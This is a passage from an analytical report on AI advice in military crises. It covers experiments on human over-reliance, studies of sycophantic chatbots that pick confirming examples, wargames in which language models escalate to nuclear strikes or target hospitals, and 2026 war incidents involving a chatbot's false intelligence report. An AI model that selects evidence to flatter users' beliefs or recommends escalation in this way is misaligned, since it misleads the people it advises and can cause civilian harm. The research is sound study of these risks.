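The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Their unaided accuracy fell from 47 to 33 percent, but they did not become reliably worse at telling the assistant's good answers from its bad ones. However, an analysis of all three experiments found that when people under time pressure consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one only 6 percent of the time.

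In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the others. But they solved 45.5 percent of the puzzles on which the assistant was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2 percent of the puzzles they worked on without it. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it cannot show which helped.

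Leaders have a much stronger incentive than 20 cents to make the right decision about war, but they seldom learn so quickly, if at all, whether they did.

Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* says the Wharton experiments found that people rely on AI "even when they know it's wrong". The experiments do not show this, because participants could identify the answers the researchers had made faulty only by solving the puzzles themselves.

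### Evidence chosen to fit a belief

A chatbot can also mislead people without telling them anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Everyone started with 2-4-6. In each of three rounds they saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be correct.

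Suppose someone guesses that the numbers go up by two. If the chatbot then offers 8-10-12, the guess looks better, though the example fits both the guess and the true rule. If it offers 2-8-14, the person learns that the guess is wrong.

Only 5.9 percent of people who used an ordinary version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 found the rule, compared with 29.5 percent when the chatbot took its sequences from a random list of even numbers. On a 100-point scale, people's confidence rose by 5 points with the ordinary chatbot and fell by 57 with the random sequences. The fall was warranted because most people in the random group still had the wrong rule. More people dropped out of that group than any other, but if all of them had failed, about 25 percent of the group would still have found the rule.

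The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as one that the researchers had told to confirm people's guesses. The choice of examples seems to have done more harm than compliments did. A version told to praise people and make them feel intelligent had a discovery rate of 11.8 percent, which was, if anything, better than the ordinary chatbot's.

Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that even a perfectly rational person could fall into this trap. Call the person's original evidence *d*₀ and the hypothesis they tell the chatbot *h*\*. A neutral source would choose its next example, *d*₁, without regard to *h*\*, and over many rounds such examples would favour the truth. An agreeable chatbot instead chooses an example that *h*\* predicts. The person does not know this, treats the example as independent evidence and becomes surer of *h*\*. Across all the hypotheses that people might start with,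 the average probability they give to any hypothesis *h* stays where it was:

average of *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

Each person can therefore grow more certain over repeated rounds while people as a group get no closer to the truth.

The same thing could happen with the missile launchers at the border. In the earlier calculation, each independent report multiplied the odds of a threat by 18. Suppose an official who suspects an attack asks a chatbot for signs of one. In a large enough archive, it will find some whether or not an attack is coming, so finding one should hardly change the odds. An official who still multiplied the odds by 18 for each sign would soon be nearly certain of an attack. A staged tool could reduce this risk by keeping the official's expected answer out of the archive search.

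The number task was abstract and took about five minutes, and nobody had a reputation at stake. Batista and Griffiths say the effect could be weaker where people hold firm political beliefs, or stronger if developers have trained models to avoid giving offence on those subjects.

### Whether explanations and sources help people catch errors

The case for transparency depends on people being better at rejecting a wrong answer when they can see where it came from. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a direct test in which 308 Americans were given difficult factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often people agreed with the chatbot.

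| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the machine's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, but about two-thirds still accepted the wrong ones. When people were given an explanation as well as sources, most of the protection against wrong answers disappeared. Error rates were high overall partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.

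People opened the sources in only about a quarter of cases, and some said the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. People were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent. One self-contradictory answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. A well-written briefing would contain fewer such contradictions.

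People can be more diligent when checking is their job. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which 64 percent of participants opened both evidence passages for every claim, and only three people opened none. Explanations did not make participants rely more on wrong answers, and they often used the evidence to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading. The two experiments differed in too many ways to prove that being assigned to check made people more diligent, but it may have, which is a plausible reason to give the checking to a named reviewer rather than a busy minister.

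Showing people how a program reached a result can also help them judge it. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that let people see the steps of a data analysis and their results. With these citations, people rated wrong claims as less accurate than they did with the program's code or no explanation. They rated correct claims as more accurate than they did with no explanation. This is good evidence for showing people the intermediate results instead of the code that produced them. However, the researchers measured only how accurate people thought the claims were, not whether they would refuse to act on them.

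A convincing source can make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then with an AI answer and its cited sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

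The harm occurred mostly when a citation seemed to support the AI's mistake. Physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign which sources looked supportive, so physicians already inclined to believe the AI may have read its sources more generously. No group saw the AI's answers without sources, so the study cannot show whether citations did more good than harm. It does suggest that a citation to an intercepted message could make a minister more certain of a mistranslation of it.

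The least encouraging result comes from *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), which tested a tool that resembles a detailed provenance record. The tool breaks an AI's answer into separate claims, matches each one to evidence in scientific papers, and marks unsupported claims and findings that the answer left out. In the study, 26 researchers and engineers at NASA edited AI-written text, once with this tool and once with ordinary citations.

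Trust in the AI fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but people's behaviour did not change detectably. On a measure where 1 means someone left the text untouched, the average was 0.73 with ordinary citations and 0.75 with the detailed record. People also found the detailed interface harder to use. They had about 20 minutes for each task, and more than half mentioned a lack of time. One said, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint."

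With only 26 people, Martin-Boyle and colleagues could have missed a moderate effect. They counted edited words, which does not show whether someone had corrected the one sentence that mattered. They also compared two kinds of source record, and no group worked without one. Still, the result counts against the expectation that a more detailed record will change decisions by itself.

Experiments on confidence scores have also had mixed results. Martin-Boyle and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which signs of uncertainty reduced over-reliance and highlighting helped people catch errors. In another experiment, marking the uncertain words in an answer made people rely less on wrong advice, but it often slowed them down and did not reliably help them tell good advice from bad. A score that makes people doubt all advice equally would be of little use to a leader deciding whether to believe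 a warning.

### The distance from an experiment to a cabinet

The participants in these experiments were cadets, officers, doctors, engineers and members of the public, not heads of government. Most worked alone for a few minutes, whereas a cabinet has advisers, rivals and usually more time. Its members might catch one another's mistakes, or each might assume that someone else had checked the forecast. Fear of starting a war could make them more careful than a participant paid 20 cents to solve a puzzle, but it could also exhaust them.

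Nearly all of the tasks had a right answer, which let the researchers tell good advice from bad. Whether to go to war also depends on what a country is willing to risk and for what purpose. These experiments can show how people might come to believe a false report about the launchers, but not whether leaders who believed it would attack, negotiate or wait.

Governments could study their own staff, but Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon is monitoring how AI tools affect the people who use them. A test of provenance records would not be difficult to arrange. Officials could receive an invented crisis containing one intercept and an ally's summary of it, and half of the officials could also receive a record of sources. If the record works, the officials who have it should put the chance of an attack near 15 percent, while the others' estimates should move towards 77 percent.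 The organisers could then repeat the exercise with whole teams and a tight deadline to see whether anyone still opens the record.

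## Experiments on how AI models advise in simulated crises

In those experiments, researchers mostly controlled whether the advice was right or wrong. Other researchers put AI models into invented crises and study what the models recommend. An invented crisis has no known right answer, so these researchers mostly measure how forceful the recommendations are and how much the recommendations change when someone rewords or repeats the question.

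### How a simulated crisis works

In the simplest tests, researchers describe a situation, offer the model a few possible responses and record which one it picks. Other tests are games that run for several turns, in which a model plays each country based on a description of its history and aims. Each turn, the model reads what the other countries have done and picks actions from a fixed menu. The researchers score each action by how far it escalates the crisis, then average the scores.

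Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an influential early game of this kind in 2024. One language model played all eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. Actions scored from −2, for steps such as starting peace negotiations, to 60, for nuclear escalation (Elbaum and Panter, 2025, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*). One nuclear attack therefore outweighs 29 rounds of peace talks, and a model that rarely escalates can still have a high average score.

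All five models that Rivera's team tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The study encouraged the belief that language models are inherently warlike, and some researchers advised against using them in national security. The models were GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, all long since replaced by newer models. The one that escalated most was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human ratings of its answers. Officials would not normally consult a model of that kind.

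### Games that reward escalation

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate game with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, announced its own next move and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

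By Payne's count, 95 percent of the games included tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets. News headlines included Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). King's College London's own summary, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), refers to threats instead of strikes. The scoring makes it hard to tell which description is right, because Payne's scale ranks a threat to destroy major cities above a limited nuclear strike, and the count covers everything from the limited strike upwards. A game could therefore count as nuclear use even if the models had only made threats.

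No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing, but the rules gave the models little reason to concede. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A threat to destroy cities had its full effect only after one side had used nuclear weapons. The models did not see the scores, but their instructions also favored forceful action. One scenario included the sentence "Success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations," and human players with those instructions might have attacked too.

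The models still behaved differently under the same rules. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight. It reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The two groups of games used different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only cause of the difference. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, but it started one twice because the game randomly made some actions more extreme to simulate accidents. Gemini chose all-out war once.

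On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional weapons, because GPT-5.2 had often done less than it threatened. GPT-5.2 instead chose several nuclear strikes, which a simulated accident turned into all-out war. In real diplomacy, an ultimatum sets a deadline like the game's last turn, and a forecast based on a government's past restraint could fail as that deadline approaches.

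*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used rules that favoured attack even more. A model advised the only nuclear-armed country in a two-country board game. The model was told that the country's leaders expected to win, that a launch would win immediately and that the enemy could not retaliate. The instructions did not mention civilians. In a version where the country was going to win without a launch, GPT-5.2 still launched in all 30 runs in English, while Claude Opus 4.6 launched in none. Touchent presented the decision as a game because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike.

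GPT-5.2 looks far more cautious in a test without such rewards. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers.

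| Study | Conditions | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Long game without a deadline | Reached the tactical nuclear level in 17% of games |
| Payne | Game with a deadline | Reached the tactical nuclear level in every game |
| Touchent | One decision, victory already certain, no retaliation possible | Launched in every English run |
| Jensen and colleagues | One decision, no reward for winning | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

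Part of the gap arises because the researchers count a game as nuclear if a model uses a nuclear weapon even once, and a long game offers many chances to do so. A model that chose nuclear use on 2 percent of turns, independently each time, would do so at least once in about a third of 20-turn games. This counting method does not explain why GPT-5.2 launched every time in a test with only one decision. It probably did so because it was told to win and faced no penalty for launching.

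### Wording, settings and repetition

If instructions can push a model towards attack, they may also hold it back. Elbaum and Panter tested this with the 2024 game and Mistral-7B, a small model that they expected to escalate readily. They first lowered its temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 1 to 0.01. This cut the average escalation score by 48 percent, from 6.37 to 3.33.

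They also added short passages to the instructions. Asking the model to write down its private thoughts on de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 percent. Asking it to balance its objectives against the risk of provoking others cut the score by 28 percent, and adding a short summary of research on escalation cut it by 8 percent. Over ten games, the eight countries took roughly six nuclear actions with the original instructions and none with the de-escalation wording.

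Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that simple changes can make at least one model much less forceful. They did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so the gentler advice could have included giving in to an aggressor. The result also means that whoever writes a few dozen words of instructions has a large influence on the advice, and someone who wanted more forceful advice could use the same method.

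Jensen's team tested wording that pushed towards force by adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of answers threatening or using nuclear weapons rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

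Even the language of a simulation can affect a model's decision. In Touchent's game where victory was already certain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs and never in Japanese. To find out why, Touchent kept the English text and added one sentence telling the model which language to reason in. The model launched in 37 percent of runs when told to reason in Japanese and in 93 percent when told to reason in English. It would probably have reasoned in English without the added sentence, yet including it raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 percent.

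Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, but nobody outside the companies can check this against the training data. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language. Where a model's advice does depend on language, two allies could ask it the same question, each in its own language, and get conflicting recommendations.

Models can also give different advice when asked the same question again. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options. On the escalation questions, all five answers matched only 43 percent of the time. In 24 percent of cases, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and neither in others. Gemini was the most consistent, with five matching answers 72 percent of the time, but it also chose nuclear use more often than any other model.

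This inconsistency also appears when models have no menu to choose from. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) let five older models write their recommendations in their own words. Their advice varied in substance as well as phrasing, although it varied less when they had to respond to a specific incident.

Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five. An official who wants that recommendation and asks five times has a 67 percent chance of getting it at least once. If the official shows the leader only that answer, it will look like the model's usual recommendation. A lower temperature would make the answers more alike, but it could also hide how close the options were. Showing the leader how often each option came up would be more honest.

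### Which country, and which model

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) covers more of ordinary diplomacy, with 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a weaker state's reforms threaten the business interests of a stronger one, which can stay out or intervene, covertly or openly. The researchers filled the roles with real countries, such as Chile and the United States, or Ukraine and Russia. They tested seven models, and Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Elbaum and Panter's summary, the models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain.

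The nuclear benchmark, by some of the same researchers, produced the opposite result. On average, models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 percent when they advised the United States, the lowest figure for any country. This benchmark tested newer models and offered nuclear options, and either change could explain the reversal. Running the older scenarios on the newer models would help separate the effects of the two changes.

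Advice should sometimes differ between countries. China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and in one follow-up check a quarter of the answers for China mentioned that promise. But advice could also differ because the model is repeating a stereotype. An analyst who asked it what North Korea would do next might then receive the stereotype as a forecast.

Models that are cautious about force do not always support agreements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in the benchmark, yet it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than most of the other models. GLM and Gemini refused about 70 percent of the time, while GPT-5.2 cooperated in 56 percent of its answers. Nearly every answer from every model opposed a state seeking its own nuclear weapons.

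The answer options probably inflated the number of refusals on arms control, because the models could only choose to cooperate or not. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small sample of these questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed cooperating on conditions. Real negotiators routinely set conditions, so a tool that offered a leader only acceptance or refusal of a treaty would leave out the most likely basis for a deal.

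To find out which facts move a model towards war, Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, wrote five scenarios in which a leader considers a military intervention. Each came with seven facts that could take one of two values, which made 640 versions in total. GPT-4o-mini rated every version 100 times, from 0 (definitely do not invade) to 100 (definitely invade). The average was 35. These were the main effects:

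| Change in the facts | Change in score |
|---|---|
| 65% of the public supports the war, instead of 25% | +25.6 |
| Chance of quick victory is at least 70%, instead of at most 30% | +22.9 |
| International condemnation is universal, instead of limited | −8.9 |
| At least 10,000 of the invader's troops die, instead of at most 1,000 | −7.6 |
| The economy shrinks by at least 5%, instead of at most 2% | −6.5 |
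| At least 10,000 civilians die, instead of at most 5,000 | −5.7 |

The seventh fact, whether the opportunity to act was about to close, made little difference. None of the seven concerned whether the invasion would be legal. Public support raised the score more than three times as much as heavy military losses lowered it. The sizes of the effects depend on the values being compared, so this does not prove that the model gave deaths so little weight. For example, the high figure for civilian deaths might be only double the low one. But the results show how much the advice could depend on an official's estimate of public opinion, which is easy to get wrong or to slant.

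Chupilkin also tested other models on a scenario that closely resembles Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave an average score of 39.1, GPT-4o-mini 32.7 and GPT-4o 2.1. OpenAI made both GPT models, so a minister could infer very little about a tool's advice from which company supplied it.

The choice of model could also affect how much civilian harm a war plan allows, which leaders must consider before approving a war. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) adapted the 2024 game to six countries, 14 turns and 30 actions, including strikes on a hospital and a refugee camp. Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per game, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 2.5 0.90. With 30 games per model, only the difference between Llama and Gemini was statistically clear.

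Six countries taking up to three actions a turn can take up to 252 actions in a game, so even Llama's strikes on civilians were a small share. A competent military staff would also not list a hospital as an option. Drinkall argues that choosing a model means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. If so, a purchasing department should not make that choice alone.

### Comparing models with people

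A model's advice may look alarming only because nobody knows what people would have done in the same game. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with graduate students in the United States who had taken part in four simulations, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. In each round, every country or organisation made one economic, one security and one political choice, each from three to six options.

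In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25 and 54 percent of the time, with Gemini and Claude agreeing most often. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent. Picking at random from three to six options would match the students' choice about 17 to 33 percent of the time, so agreement in the second round was little better than chance.

Solopova and colleagues see this as a sign that models update their strategies differently from people. There may be a simpler explanation in the prompt, which asks a model for its decisions in both rounds in a single reply, whereas the students heard and discussed the results of the first round before choosing again. If the models did not receive those results, they were responding to a different situation. There was also only one set of student decisions for comparison, so nobody knows how often two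 groups of students would have agreed.

Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round, but the models' explanations still stressed stability, coordination and avoiding risk. The way the explanations were labelled may account for some of this emphasis, because the category "strategic stability and de-escalation" also included arguments about deterrence and the balance of power. Still, a leader who read only the explanations could think the advice was milder than it was.

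Students also lack the experience of officials. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US-China wargame in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) uses the historical record instead, comparing how eight models behaved in a simulated dispute over Greenland with how states behaved in real territorial disputes from 1945 to 2015. The historical record avoids the artificiality of a game, but it contains no war between nuclear-armed great powers to compare with Payne's results.

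Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating such games as evidence about human crises at all. Wargames exist to study how people judge under pressure, including what they say in the discussion afterwards, while a game between models shows only how models behave. Panda and Reddie expect models to escalate because of the text they were trained on. Books on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve more than how to accept a defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on their threats being believed, and keep their doubts private.

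That explanation is plausible, but it does not account for the differences between models presumably trained on many of the same books. Later training and the instructions in each test must also matter. Their objection does not undermine the main practical use of these experiments, because a government that plans to take advice from a model needs to know how the model behaves, whether or not it resembles a person.

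### From a game to a real decision

Militaries already use models to advise human strategists, as Payne told Axios, but in most of the longer games the model played the leader rather than an adviser, and its choice took effect immediately. A real leader can ask about the assumptions behind the advice, consult a diplomat, call the other side or ignore the model. People often accept wrong advice from a machine, but none of these games tested whether a leader would accept a model's recommendation to attack.

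By December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released newer models than any in these experiments. Only new tests can show whether the newer models are more or less restrained. But older models may still be in use. According to Drinkall, GPT-4o gained clearance for classified American systems in January 2025, and secure systems can be slow to change.

A leader who receives a recommendation therefore needs its provenance record to show which model and version produced it, and under what instructions. The record should also show what options the model could choose from and whether it gave the same answer when run again. In the case of the missile launchers at the border, the leader might read on the first page of the briefing that the model had recommended a blockade in three runs out of five and talks in the other two, and that the planning staff had written the list of options. The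 leader could then ask the staff what they had left off the list and why the model's recommendations varied.

Public tests can't show how a particular government's tool will behave, because its own instructions, secret documents and connections to other software could each change its advice. Jensen and colleagues want independent testers to evaluate each system as its users will run it. The testers would have to repeat the tests after any change to the model or its instructions, even a single added sentence.

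## What the Iran war of 2026 showed about AI-assisted decisions

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used AI to sort intelligence, propose targets and plan strikes, so the war offers a rare chance to see how officers use AI output when making real decisions. Most of what the public knows comes from journalists quoting anonymous sources.

### The Chinese ship

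In spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. In September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the report was false and that the military had used AI in preparing it.

An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo manifest, on which US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had supplied some intelligence. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Ynet, in its account of CNN's story, points out that decision-makers are used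 to relying on documents in that format.

The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found that it came from a chatbot, and stopped the operation.

According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four of CNN's sources said that the military moved to intercept the ship, but only two said that personnel were preparing to board, and only two said that aircraft were airborne. Only one source called the AI-generated report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

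CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Which kind of chatbot it was may not matter much, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick". Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* repeats the remark. The Pentagon neither confirmed nor denied the story. An official told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to verifying all intelligence rigorously.

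The accounts of CNN's reporting also leave out who asked for the closer look, and why. Officers may always re-examine the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, which would mean a safeguard worked, though very late. But the United States was lucky if the check happened only because one officer was suspicious. It is also unclear how senior the person who approved the interception was, and whether any political leader knew of it.

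### What the recipients could not see

Officials discovered the chatbot's role only when they looked more closely, so the report evidently did not make that role clear. The table lists what the report's readers probably lacked at each step and what a provenance record would have given them.

| Step | What recipients could not see | What a provenance record would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst asks about the manifest | That a chatbot had answered the question, and how the analyst had worded it | The prompt, the model and its version, and a link to the original manifest |
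| The chatbot combines its sources | Which statements came from intercepts, which from public material and which from neither | A source for each statement, and a blank where the chatbot had made the connection itself |
| AI writes the finding up | That software had supplied the official style as well as the conclusion | A second AI entry, with the text before and after |
| The report circulates | Whether anyone had checked the cargo | A reviewer's name, or "None" |
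| Forces prepare to board | How much of the case depended on one chatbot answer | Every report about the cargo traced to its origin |

Rewriting the chatbot's claim in the usual format probably did as much damage as the original mistake. An officer who received a page copied from a chatbot would have recognized it and might have asked for the manifest. With the usual headings and phrasing, the same claim looked like a trained analyst's work. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) also notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look conventional.

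If a duty officer had opened it, a provenance record would have shown that nobody had compared the conclusion with the manifest. Someone could have made that comparison before any aircraft took off, although the record itself would not have identified the cargo. The NASA staff who tested a detailed source record hardly changed how they edited, even though they were not working under wartime pressure. A plain notice on the first page that a chatbot had identified the cargo and no one had checked would have been more likely to alert the officer.

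Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI has increased the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts who are used to the tools may trust them too readily. One source said such errors were not isolated. Different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under different instructions, and they have no single set of rules for how staff must verify the output.

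### How close it came to war

The claim that the report almost started a war is one person's judgement. Under the law of naval warfare, a state at war may stop and search a neutral merchant ship if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the ship is carrying contraband to the enemy. The United States could have presented the boarding as part of its existing war, citing the false report as its grounds for suspicion, but China could have treated the boarding as an attack on a Chinese ship.

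Something similar happened in 1993 without any AI. The United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed it for weeks until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, where inspectors found none of the chemicals. China was furious and the United States refused to apologise, but nobody fired a shot.

In 1993 the two governments had time to negotiate, but in 2026 the United States was already fighting Iran and its forces were about to board. The ship incident is therefore good evidence that a chatbot's mistake can lead to an armed operation, but much weaker evidence that the operation would have caused a war. It also shows that people may not realize that a decision they are making could widen a war. Officers reading about a suspicious cargo would have been thinking about how to seize it, and might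 not have asked whether the United States should risk a fight with China.

### Maven and Claude

The US military plans strikes with the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. Maven merges more than 150 data inputs and sits between the first intelligence entries and the later reviews, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven can suggest targets, help rank them and work out the fuel and munitions for each strike. Anthropic's language model Claude is one of the models that feed it. The military used Claude in the campaign even though Anthropic and the Pentagon were publicly disputing its military use.

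Reports differ on how much Claude did. Albergotti writes that it scanned and summarised documents, and that language models were far from able to make targeting decisions. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both could be true if Claude summarised files on sites that Maven then ranked. Establishing who was responsible for a strike requires knowing whether the software found the site or only moved it up a list that people had compiled years before. Albergotti's sources say that AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites come from lists that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, has built over decades.

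People still approved the strikes. Under US doctrine, intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders review a proposed target before a crew launches a weapon. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*. Staff once spent hours listing proposed targets and assessing how they suited an operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

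A person cannot check a target as quickly as Maven can suggest one. If a reviewer needs half an hour to compare old and new satellite photographs of a site and search for it online, a thousand sites would take 500 hours. Working 12-hour days, twenty reviewers could finish in a little over two days, while one reviewer would need six weeks. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September made the general point that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate it, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

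Political leaders did much to set the pace. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry into the school strike told Bloomberg that the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming aerial assault, which shortened the time for finalising targets. Maven bears on the decision to start a war because software that can prepare a thousand strikes in minutes gives leaders the option of a much larger opening attack. Whoever presents that option should also tell them how many of the targets someone has recently checked.

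### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, although officials say some Pentagon staff knew within hours that it had hit the school.

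The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite photographs showed a fence between the school and the base by 2016, and brightly painted walls and a football pitch by 2018, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 and wrote a note about them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a military facility. The Decoder reports that this database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry.

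Sources disagree about how old the information was. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* repeats a *New York Times* finding that targeting officials used photographs about seven years old, which did not show the school. But photographs from 2019 should have shown the fence and the pitch, so either the reviewers missed these features or the photographs were older. CNN's sources said in July that much of the intelligence on the first targets was more than ten years old, including the data on the base beside the school.

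#### People or software

Albergotti reported in March that people, not AI, were to blame, citing former officers and others familiar with the campaign. Analysts had missed the changes in the photographs, or had not entered public information about the school in the database. An internet search would have found the school, and Reuters found it in a list of Iranian businesses. On this account, AI would have been less likely to make the mistake, because it can compare far more photographs and documents than people can.

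That is convincing about where the error began, but it does not settle whether the software made people less likely to catch it. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry later told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but said that users of such tools often come to expect things the contract does not promise.

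Three people told CNN in July that the Pentagon's targeting systems carried warnings that some records on Iranian targets were out of date, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two said that the commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency" and that this directly contributed to the school strike. "It was obviously old info," one source said (quoted in Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Analysts had updated the records on mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites until later.

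The two accounts imply different kinds of fault. If commanders saw a warning and overrode it, they made their own decision, and the charge against them for any resulting civilian deaths is recklessness. Officers who saw no warning and assumed the data was current would be closer to negligent. They trusted a machine because it raised no alarm, a mistake that the West Point experiment could not test. Both may have happened if the warning appeared in one system while other officers were looking at another. Investigators could find out from a log of who opened the school's file, what the screen showed them and when they approved the strike.

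#### Whether anyone verified the target

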